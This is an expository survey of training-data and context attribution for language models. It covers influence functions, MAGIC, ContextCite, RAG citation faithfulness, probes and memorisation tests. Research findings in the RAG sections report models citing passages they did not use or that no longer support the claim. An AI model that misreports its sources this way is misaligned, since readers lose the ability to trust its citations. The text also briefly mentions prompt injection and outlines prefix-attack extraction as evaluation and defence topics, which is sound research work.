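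They also tried a much faster score, which measures only how strongly the concept is present in the hidden state for a training example. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, against 1,161 for influence functions, and in many cases it worked about as well. The speed is useful, but the result complicates the use of retraining as a test of faithfulness, because the faster score doesn't estimate what training did. It works because training on malicious examples tends to make a model malicious, and a careful reader could use the same reasoning to choose which examples to delete. Successfully changing the model's behavior by removing examples therefore shows that those examples mattered, but not that the method tracked how the model learned.

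Another way to choose what to explain is to subtract influence on a wrong sentence from influence on the matching correct one, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. Ranking examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant ones for "himself" and "herself", or for words that need a negation. But someone who asks why a model wrote a sentence usually has no matching wrong sentence, and has to decide what the alternative would have been.

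### Following the whole training run

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies of large language models have found only a weak correspondence between influence estimates and the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. The best reply is that these results concern approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates exactly how the final loss would respond to a small change in each document's weight. It needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

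MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation. It starts from the query loss at the end and works backwards through the training steps, finding how a small change in the weights at each step would have affected that loss. It multiplies this effect by the change each document made to the weights at that step, then adds up the results across steps to get each document's score. A single backward pass scores all the documents.

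In the earlier run on 1, 2 and 6, in that order, removing the 1 had a true effect of 0.18, but TracIn's estimate was 2.375. MAGIC's estimate would be much closer. The step on the 1 moved the prediction by 0.5, and the two later steps each halved this difference, leaving 0.125 at the end. At the final prediction of 3.625, the query loss changes by 1.375 for each unit of movement, so MAGIC's estimate would be $0.125\times1.375\approx0.17$.

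Ilyas and Engstrom tested influence methods on real networks by removing random parts of the training data, retraining with every random choice fixed, and comparing the new losses with each method's predictions. When they fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights and removed 1 percent of its data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the existing methods. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects, whereas the other methods' estimates were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

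Part of this gap may come from the choice of test. Removing 1 percent of the data changes the loss only slightly, so effects specific to one training run can easily outweigh the average effect across runs. MAGIC follows the particular run and can predict these effects, while a method that estimates the average cannot. But some researchers want predictions for a particular run because they are asking about one model.

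MAGIC's accuracy declines as more data are removed, because its estimates are still linear. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. When many pages repeat a fact, each page gets a low score, and adding up those scores won't show the effect of removing all the pages.

The main obstacle to using MAGIC is the computation it needs, since each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. For a single query on a small model, this is still much less than other methods need. MAGIC took 15 minutes with the image classifier, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. But further queries add hardly any computation to those methods, while MAGIC has to start again each time. Using it to explain each of the 5,415 answers in Chang and colleagues' study separately would take the equivalent of at least 16,000 pretraining runs. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth,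 which ordinary training often isn't. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to leave the first few hundred steps out of the analysis, which then misses documents that mattered only in those steps.

### Where the word "faithful" is earned

These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to judge faithfulness by degrees, for particular models and inputs. MAGIC has the strongest claim to faithfulness. It predicts almost exactly how a model would have behaved if a small random part of its fine-tuning data had been removed, provided all the random choices in the training run are fixed. Nobody has shown this for the pretraining of a large model, which is the source of most of its knowledge.

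EK-FAC and K-FAC find causes in a weaker sense. In small models, they identify large groups of sentences that matter for a point of grammar, and retraining confirms that the groups matter. They do not accurately predict the effect of removing a single document, and Bae and colleagues' analysis gives good reasons not to expect them to. TrackStar finds some of the sentences from which a model learns a fact, but no one has retrained an 8-billion-parameter model without the passages TrackStar ranks highest. Simpler gradient comparisons were the least reliable methods in nearly every test, at least until Yu and colleagues changed the loss.

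The page at the top of an influence ranking may have caused the output, and the ranking is stronger evidence of this if the method has passed a retraining test on a similar model and task. To show that the page caused the output, a developer would have to remove it and any pages that repeat it, then retrain the model more than once.

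## When the model reads the source before it answers

When a document is in the prompt, a developer can test whether it affected the answer by deleting it and running the same model again. Doing the same test for a training document requires training the model again without it.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents that match a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model then computes its answer from the question and the documents. Abolghasemi (2026) points out in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* that the documents can contain information that was not in the model's training data.

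A retrieved document can therefore both support an answer and cause it. If the search finds a page with Carleton College's address, the model can take the address from that page even if its training data contained nothing about the college.

### Three things a citation can mean

Many RAG systems instruct the model to end each sentence with the number of a retrieved document. A reader might take the number to mean that the document supports the sentence, that the model had the document in its prompt, or that the answer depended on the document. The reader can check the first by reading the document and the second by looking at a record of the prompt, but neither check shows whether the answer depended on the document.

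*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if all three are true. In its example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved page gives Berlin as the capital, and another mentions Berlin's nightlife. A model may write "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite the page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A model that only looks for the word "Berlin" might cite the nightlife page instead, and a careful reader would notice. Nobody can detect the correct but unfaithful citation from the answer alone, because a model that used the page would produce the same text.

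An answer can also depend on a page that doesn't support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something false. A search for text that supports the false statement may find nothing, but a test of which passages the answer depends on would find the one the model misread.

Some work on "provenance" identifies which sources support a text. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces each sentence of a text to sentences in a given set of documents and labels the relationship, for instance as quotation or inference. Its annotators and the 11 models it tested worked only from the texts, so the labels show which sentences could account for the text, but not whether its writer needed them.

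### Removing a page from the prompt

The simplest test of dependence is the leave-one-out effect, applied to the prompt. For an answer $R$, a question $Q$ and retrieved text $C$, the effect of a source $s$ is

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus s,Q)$$

Suppose two models both give "USA" a probability of 0.99 with Carleton's address page in the prompt. Without the page, the probability falls to 0.20 for one model and to 0.97 for the other, which learned the fact in training. The effect is 1.60 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

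The weights stay the same throughout, so chance differences between training runs don't matter. The program also doesn't need to sample new answers, because it only computes the probability of the answer the model already gave. A developer can therefore measure the effect directly, whereas influence functions have to estimate it.

Measuring the effect of removing each sentence from a long prompt takes one run per sentence. Like leave-one-out retraining, this test misses information that several pages repeat.

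### Random removals and a linear model

ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed at MIT, removes many sentences at once:

1. The program divides the retrieved text into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes $n$ copies of the prompt and keeps each sentence in each copy with a probability of one half. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records which sentences are left.
3. For each copy, it runs the model to find $f(v)$, the probability of the original answer.
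4. It converts this probability to log-odds, $g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better.
5. It fits a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up one weight for each sentence present:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i)-b-w\cdot v_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

6. The weight $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$.

The first term makes the predictions accurate. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, with $\lambda$ controlling how strongly. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the retrieved text has 98 sentences, and ContextCite needs only 32 runs. Without the penalty, 32 runs couldn't determine 98 weights. Two sentences are mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both is roughly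 the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

A user can also ask about one statement in a longer answer. The program then keeps everything the model wrote before that statement and computes the probability of the statement alone. This can hide some of the statement's dependence on the sources. For example, if the model has already written that the college is in Minnesota, it will probably write "USA" whether or not the address page is still in the prompt.

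Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and a set of news articles to summarise. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the statement fell. The other was the linear datamodeling score, using random sets of sentences instead of random parts of the training data, so it required only more runs of the same model.

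With just 32 runs per statement, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. One used attention weights, which control how much each token's computation draws on earlier tokens. It came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi. Another ranked sentences by how similar their embeddings were to the statement's, as a search for supporting text might. So even within a single prompt, similarity in meaning identified what the model had used less reliably than ContextCite did.

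The results can also help check facts. If the sentences an answer depended on don't support it, the answer may well be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge its own answers, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole retrieved text. ContextCite also found prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page to control the model's answer. The injected text influences the answer without being evidence for it, and ContextCite ranked it as the top source more than 95 percent of the time.

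### Shapley values and divergence

Repeated information affects ContextCite less than single removals, but it remains a problem. Suppose that the log-odds of "USA" are −2 (a probability of 0.12) without the address and 2 (a probability of 0.88) if at least one page gives it. With enough random removals and no penalty, the scores for each page would be:

| Pages that give the address | Removing one page | ContextCite | Shapley value |
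|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

With five pages, a page makes a difference only when the other four are all missing. That happens in only 1 in 16 random copies, so ContextCite gives each page a low score. The Shapley value always divides the full effect of 4 among the pages.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values by running the model on different subsets of the retrieved documents. The exact calculation is practical only for a few documents, because five documents have 32 subsets and 20 have more than a million. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids the extra runs by having another model judge how well each source supports the answer, and divides the credit on that basis. This may be a fair way to reward publishers, but the resulting Shapley values measure support and don't show whether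 a source caused the model to give that answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead remove one sentence at a time and look at more than the probability of the answer. At each token of the original answer, they compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the sentence. If these two sets of probabilities are $P$ and $P'$ and their average is $M$, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

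$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,P')=\tfrac12\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\tfrac12\sum_t P'(t)\log\frac{P'(t)}{M(t)}$$

The divergence at each token is zero if removing the sentence changes nothing, and it can't exceed $\log 2$. A sentence's score is the sum of these divergences over all tokens of the answer. Because the divergence is never negative, the score doesn't show whether the sentence made the answer more or less likely.

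Li and colleagues report an average improvement of about 10.7 percent in accuracy over earlier methods, and up to three times the speed. On their longest dataset, with about 94 sentences per prompt, the version of ContextCite with 32 runs needed less computation than their method but was less accurate. They counted a result as accurate when the top-ranked sentence was one that the dataset lists as supporting the right answer, so a method that correctly found a misleading sentence would lose points. Tests that judge influence methods by whether they find pages stating a fact have the same weakness.

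### When the model already knows the answer

A model's memory has much the same effect as another copy of the page. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that the scores of existing methods depend on whether a fact is only in the prompt or also in the weights. A supporting passage can get a low score because the model already knows the fact. A low score can therefore mean either that the model didn't need the page or that the page has nothing to do with the question.

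Editing a page can reveal an influence that removing it would miss. Suppose a model can answer that Carleton College is in the USA without reading the page that gives the college's address. Removing that page would change almost nothing. But if someone edits the page to put the college in Canada and the model then writes "Canada", the page can determine the model's answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, made such changes on a large scale. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classed the model's claim as coming from the passages if it gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

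The researchers asked 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages. Among five Qwen2.5 models, the share of claims classed as memory rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 13.3 percent for the largest (14 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7 percent. These rates were very sensitive to small details of the procedure, and were about twice as high when the researchers edited the passages but forgot to edit their titles.

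In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims classed as coming from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for the other claims. These citations pointed to passages that no longer contained the value, so they would mislead a reader who treats a citation as a sign that the model used the page.

The classification is less certain because it depends on how far the date is changed. For the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, changing dates by 2 to 5 years gave a memory rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for changes of 120 to 200 years. Presumably the model is more likely to reject an implausible date. But the original answer was the same in both tests, so it could be classified as coming from the page in one and from memory in the other. Wallat and colleagues explicitly allow that a model may fall back on its memory when someone alters the page it had been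 using. The test shows which source the model uses when the page and its memory conflict, which may not be the source of the original answer.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false value from the passage and the value from its memory, with an objection that the passage seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages, although memory clearly affected them too.

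Abbas and colleagues also tested whether other methods could identify the memory claims without changing the passages again. Methods that remove single passages did only slightly better than guessing. Given one claim of each kind, they would pick the memory claim 54 to 67 percent of the time. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the passages raised this to 79 percent on average. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this comparison measures what the model knew, not what it used, and that it isn't accurate enough to act on.

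Entailment checks did no better than chance. The researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage, so a good check should have detected that the cited passage gave a different date. This suggests that the entailment models were bad at comparing dates, although the researchers tried four of them. Abbas and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That would defeat an entailment check in ordinary use, but in this experiment no passage contained the remembered date.

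### Citations that follow a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding text to the prompt. They gave Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere designed for RAG, real users' questions with five retrieved passages each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and ran the model again. A phrase alone is not evidence for a claim, so they treated a citation of the altered passage as post-rationalisation.

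When the phrase was planted in a random passage, the model cited that passage for it in 12 percent of cases. The figure was 57 percent for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the cases in which the old phrase appeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, which could easily mislead, because the figure is how often the model cited a passage for a planted phrase in one version of the test, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the statement without the planted phrase.

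*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

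When the passage was relevant but the model hadn't cited it, this happened for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9 percent on one based on web pages. The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers had chosen these passages because they were cited, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100 percent. With the planted words, 79 to 90 percent were cited somewhere in the new answer, which could have been mistaken for an effect of the words if there had been no control.

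Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

Planting words shows that a citation can depend on something other than evidence, but not where the answer came from. The model may have used the article about Ledger both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. Abbas and colleagues summarise a study by van Dort and Heuss (2026) that found something similar inside one model with 8 billion weights, where shallow shortcuts produced the citations in parallel with the answer.

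Labels on documents can also affect which ones a model cites. Abolghasemi gave three models sets of ten documents, only one of which contained the answer, and labelled each document as written by a human or a language model. When a human had written the relevant document and a language model had written the others, 59.9 percent of Llama 3's citations were correct with true labels and 44.8 percent with the labels swapped, though the text was identical. The share of correct answers fell much less, from 79.0 to 76.2 percent. Mistral and GPT-4 were also more likely to cite documents labelled as human.

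Citations in AI search products may fail even the simpler test of whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. Abbas and colleagues cite an audit by Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in generative search engines' answers. The products have changed a lot since then, so this figure is a poor guide to how they perform now.

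### Looking for the source in hidden states

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) use a probe, a small classifier, to try to tell from a model's hidden states whether an answer comes from the prompt or from the weights. To train it, they needed answers whose source they already knew, so they used Wikipedia passages to build examples in which only one source was available.

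For each passage, they picked a name and tested with three prompts whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to answer from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They then recorded the model's hidden states while it completed a sentence that called for the name. The main version of the probe takes a weighted average $\bar h$ of the hidden states from all layers and computes

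$$p(\text{memory})=\sigma(w\cdot\bar h+b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets $w$, $b$ and the weights of the layers.

Using the hidden states at the first token of the answer, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on new passages for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The score combines precision and recall for both sources and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording was enough to identify the source in some cases but far from all.

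The probe was also 92 to nearly 100 percent accurate on two other sets of questions. These sets are easy to tell apart because one always includes a passage with the answer and the other has no passages, so Brink and colleagues ran harder tests. When they paired irrelevant passages with facts the models could recall without a passage, the probe correctly attributed 92 percent of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words, the probe's accuracy fell to 72 percent, and a more complex version did little better than guessing, at 54 percent. This suggests the probe partly detects whether the answer is in the prompt, rather than whether the model used it.

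This matters most for questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe attributed 87 percent of these answers to the prompt, and Brink and colleagues infer that models prefer the prompt when both are available. But the probe's training data included no such cases, and nobody knows the right labels for them. Removing or changing the passage would be a useful check, though for these questions removing it and changing it might give different results.

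The probe also works only for the model it was trained on, and it does less well on answers that don't centre on a name. It doesn't identify which documents in the prompt or the training data influenced the answer.

### What taught the model to use the page

Even a perfect test of whether an answer depends on the prompt explains only part of what caused the answer. Suppose the address page puts Carleton College in "Northfield, Minnesota" without naming a country, and the model answers "USA". Removing the page might change the answer to "Canada", which would show that the answer depended on the page. But the model must have learned from its training data that Minnesota is an American state, and removing text from the prompt can't show which documents it learned that from.

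How a model treats its sources also comes from its training. Examples are Llama 3's preference for documents labelled as human and the Qwen model's habit of objecting to implausible dates. A developer could try to trace such behaviour by computing influence scores for the whole prompt and answer, including the retrieved page. Those scores would have the same problems as influence estimates for any other output, and checking them would again require retraining.

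## What access, cost and purpose decide

Few people who want to know where a model's text came from can retrain the model. Many can't see its weights or training data either, which limits the questions they can answer.

| What someone has | What they can look for | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The text and a collection of documents | Documents that support the text | BM25, embeddings, RARR |
| The prompt and the model's output probabilities | Retrieved passages that the answer depends on | ContextCite |
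| The training corpus | Training documents with the same wording | OLMoTrace |
| The corpus and the finished weights | Documents to which the finished model is sensitive | EK-FAC |
| The corpus, the weights and the optimiser's running averages | Similar documents, with gradients corrected as in training | TrackStar |
| The corpus and checkpoints from training | Documents that changed the output during training | TracIn |
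| Everything needed to repeat the training run | The effect of leaving documents out | MAGIC, retraining |

The optimiser's averages matter less than the other requirements. When Chang and colleagues searched Wikipedia sentences with TrackStar's question-specific correction switched off, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.295 with these averages and 0.290 without them.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. TrackStar keeps 65,536 numbers for every training passage, so its index of 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage of some 440 tokens. A verbatim search needs far less space per token. Barmina and colleagues indexed Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Ai2's OLMo 3 model, which has about 6 trillion tokens. Their index takes up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. At TrackStar's rate per token, an index of the same corpus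 would take up about 3,300 terabytes.

Answering a query also takes less work with a text index. OLMoTrace usually responds within five seconds. TrackStar compares each query with every stored vector, so it has to read all 87 terabytes, although it can handle many queries in one pass. The same text index works for any model trained on the corpus, whereas TrackStar needs a new set of gradients for each model.

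### Stand-ins for a closed model

The developer of a closed model lets people use it but keeps its weights secret, so outsiders can't compute its gradients. If they have the training data, they can train their own model on the same data and compute influence scores for that model instead.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested stand-ins with TRAK, the gradient method that did badly in Chang and colleagues' large search. The researchers used 50 versions of each target model, each trained on a random part of its data, to calculate the linear datamodeling score. This score is 1 if the stand-in's scores rank these versions' results in exactly the right order.

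| Target model | Stand-in | Size relative to target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 (text) | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 (text) | A very small GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Multilayer perceptron | 0.04 | 0.052 |

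A stand-in model can be much smaller than the target, but it needs a similar architecture. TinyResNet did twice as well as a stand-in as ResNet-18, which has over 150 times as many weights but an architecture less like the target's. An outsider who has to guess the target's architecture may therefore get almost nothing useful.

Querying the target hardly helped. When the researchers trained some stand-ins to imitate the target's output probabilities, DistilGPT2's score rose only from 0.165 to 0.168. Two models can give similar outputs and still have different gradients, just as the two Carleton models gave the same answer for different reasons.

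In another experiment, the researchers computed scores for GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The version that had never trained on the data scored slightly higher, at 0.182, than the fine-tuned version, at 0.161. They find this encouraging because it could remove the need for training. But it also suggests that the scores depend mainly on which texts are related, and only a little on what a model learned from them.

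The test can't settle this, because it measures how training on certain data usually affects a model of a certain type. The researchers say it doesn't evaluate explanations of one trained model. A stand-in trained without querying the target is model-independent in the sense used here, since it would give the same ranking for any two closed models trained on the same data. It can only suggest where models of this kind tend to learn something, which may not be where the target learned it.

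The experiments also assume that outsiders have the whole training set. The researchers point to laws that require more openness, such as the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish summaries of their training data, but nobody can score individual documents from a summary.

People without the training data can still search the web for pages that support an answer. They can also remove a retrieved page from a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service know which examples they supplied and can pay to repeat the fine-tuning without some of them, but they can't trace anything the model learned earlier.

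### Checking a claim, or auditing its source

Someone who wants to check a model's claim that Carleton College is in the USA needs a supporting source, which a web search can usually find. Knowing what caused the model to make the claim wouldn't settle whether it is true, because training can lead a model to a correct guess or to a falsehood.

An auditor may instead have a fixed collection of documents and want to know which of them supplied the fact in a model's answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests this with 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles. Three language models wrote the articles, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and articles whose subjects seemed to be real. They then trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and variants of them, and asked the models five short questions about each article.

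Some variants state the same facts in different words, so finding one of these counts as a success. Others are decoys, which the researchers call anti-documents. They keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording, but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that only recognises the subject would rank them highly.

Li and colleagues also changed the questions by replacing words with unrelated ones, setting the questions in a role-play, surrounding them with filler, or asking them indirectly. These changes make it harder to find the source by comparing wording.

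They compared eleven existing text-matching methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines an embedding search with a comparison between a document's hidden states and the tokens in the answer. ScoringModel is a small network that they trained on answers whose source they knew. It gives the answer $r$ and each document $D$ a compatibility score $s(r,D)$, and its training loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)}+\sum_{D^-}e^{s(r,D^-)}}$$

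Here $D^+$ is the right document and the sum covers the wrong ones. If the right document scores 2 and a single unrelated one scores −3, the loss is 0.007, so the network learns very little from the comparison. If the wrong document is instead a decoy that scores 1.9, the loss is 0.64, which forces the network to learn to score documents by whether they contain the fact.

These are the percentages of questions for which each method found a right document in its top ten, averaged over the nine models:

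| Question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Added filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel did best overall in tests on articles whose questions weren't used to train it. But an auditor would need many answers with known sources to train such a network, and even with that training, ScoringModel found few sources for indirect questions.

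The comparison also includes no influence methods and leaves out BM25, which did well in most earlier tests. The only methods based purely on shared words used MinHash, which estimates the share of two texts' combined phrases that appear in both. A five-word answer scores near zero against a whole article, which helps explain why MinHash found a source at most 0.1 percent of the time for the two largest models.

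The measure also counts a list with a decoy first and the real article second as a complete success, although an auditor might stop at the decoy.

Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank is evidence that it supports an answer, not proof that the document caused it. Their labels record which article a question came from, and the decoys appear to be among the variants in the training text. If so, a decoy with a changed date could have taught a model the wrong date, and a method that correctly identified the decoy as the source would lose points. Removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model would test whether they caused the answers.

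### Changing a model by changing its data

A developer who wants to correct a model's mistake needs to know what caused it, because deleting a page that merely contains the same mistake may change nothing. The developer also has the most access to the model and can often retrain it.

Finding the passage that led to a model's answer doesn't show that the passage should be deleted. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the model wrote that Victoria Park is in the United Kingdom, but the answer key listed Australia. The passage TrackStar ranked highest described a Victoria Park in London. Both countries have a Victoria Park, so the model wasn't wrong, and deleting the passage would only have deprived the model of a true fact.

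When the passage really is false, influence scores can lead the developer to text that a search for the mistake would miss, such as a passage that teaches a misleading association. Once the developer has found a false page, text search is a good way to find its copies, each of which may have a low influence score because removing it alone would change little. The developer still has to retrain, at least on a small scale, to see whether the mistake goes away.

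Developers who only want better training data often don't need to explain any particular output. In the study of stand-ins, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60 percent of examples with the highest TRAK scores. This selection beat a random one, and it worked about as well whether they computed the scores before or after fine-tuning, so they didn't need the finished model's gradients.

### Showing that a model copied

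To show that a model copied a text, an investigator needs both a close match and some evidence about the model, because a short match may be a coincidence and a document can influence an output without sharing its wording.

A standard test of memorisation is the prefix attack, in which researchers give a model the start of a training document and see whether it continues the text word for word. This measures what the model can reproduce. Barmina and colleagues also measured its propensity, meaning how much training data it reproduces when the prompts aren't designed to extract any, and compared the two.

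They studied three models with public training data: OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights; Comma, with 7 billion; and DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on mostly Danish text. Each model received five kinds of prompt:

1. nothing except the marker that begins a document;
2. one common word;
3. everyday sentences;
4. sentences from sources that resemble the training data but weren't part of it;
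5. the first 50 tokens of training documents, for the prefix attack.

The researchers removed any everyday or similar sentence that appeared in full in the training data, so that it couldn't accidentally act as a prefix attack. They collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the whole corpus for matches.

Barmina and colleagues needed to know how long an accidental match can be to judge which matches were meaningful. They used the everyday and similar sentences as a rough guide, since these had not come from the corpus. These sentences shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpus on average, and never more than 49. The researchers therefore counted outputs that shared at least 50 tokens in a row with a training document, leaving out repetitive loops.

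Such matches occurred in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs after everyday sentences, 1.4 to 2.8 percent after similar sentences and 9.0 to 13.6 percent in the prefix attack. With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9 percent for DFM Decoder's English training data to 41.4 percent for OLMo 3. DFM Decoder's figure was low because the model mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

The researchers summarise the comparison with a propensity score. If $f_p$ is the rate of copying with an ordinary prompt and $f_c$ is the rate in the prefix attack, the score is

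$$\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}$$

For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is $41.4/(41.4+9.0)\approx0.82$. A score above 0.5 means the model copied more without the attack than with it. The score doesn't measure how much a model copies, since a rate of 1 percent in both settings gives 0.5, and so does a rate of 40 percent in both. Barmina and colleagues therefore also report the two rates.

Most of the long matches in outputs generated without a prompt were licences, code, templates and similar text, which usually occurs many times in a corpus. But Comma also reproduced passages that occur only once in its corpus, in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent in the prefix attack.

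The study also shows why it helps to search the whole corpus. In the prefix attack, the models produced the true continuation of the chosen document in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so a test that checks only for the expected continuation would miss it.

These results can't show how often a chatbot copies, because the models had not been trained to follow instructions and the prompts were not a sample of what users ask. Barmina and colleagues also warn that a low score doesn't show that a particular author's work is safe, and that their scores don't correspond to any legal standard. For an author with a specific complaint, a long match with a passage that appears nowhere else would be better evidence than any average.

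### Paying or crediting authors

People disagree about whether credit should go to supporting or contributing sources. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* takes the view that authors deserve payment for what their work did to the model. It argues that a fair assessment has to measure how each document influenced a specific model, and that similarity between texts doesn't measure this.

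Paying authors whose text influenced a model's answer has some appeal, because an author whose page the model never used seems to have no claim on the model's profits, however well the page supports the answer. Payment by cause could also reward authors who taught the model a style or a method but wrote nothing that supports a particular sentence. If a model guesses Carleton's country from thousands of pages about other colleges, the payment would go to whoever wrote those pages.

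The other view is that credit should go to the work whose content an answer passes on. MaxShapley, for instance, divides credit among retrieved pages by how well they support an answer. Readers and authors can check the credit by reading the pages, without the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. Like an ordinary citation, credit by support also tells readers where to find the evidence.

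Both rules have trouble with repetition. If five authors each publish the same fact and one page is enough to teach it, payment by leave-one-out effect gives them nothing, while the Shapley value gives each a fifth of the money. But if one of them then posts three more copies, that author has four of the eight pages and gets half of the money. Payment by support can be exploited in the same way, and it also rewards people who write pages to match popular answers.

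Payment by cause is also difficult because nobody can confidently measure the effect of one document on a large model. If influence scores were used to calculate small payments to millions of authors, the amounts would depend heavily on the choice of method. Developers could more realistically estimate the effect of a whole archive by training smaller models with and without it. For crediting a single answer, support is the more practical basis, as long as nobody presents it as proof that the model learned from the supporting page.

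### Building tracing into training

Some researchers try to avoid choosing between quick searches and compute-heavy causal estimates by training a model to track its sources. In *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to name the dataset behind its answer.

Each training example appears in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a debug marker before the question and a tag after the answer that names the dataset. The total loss is

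$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debug}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the tagged examples count. Afterwards, a developer who adds the marker to a question gets an answer and a tag, while ordinary users get only the answer.

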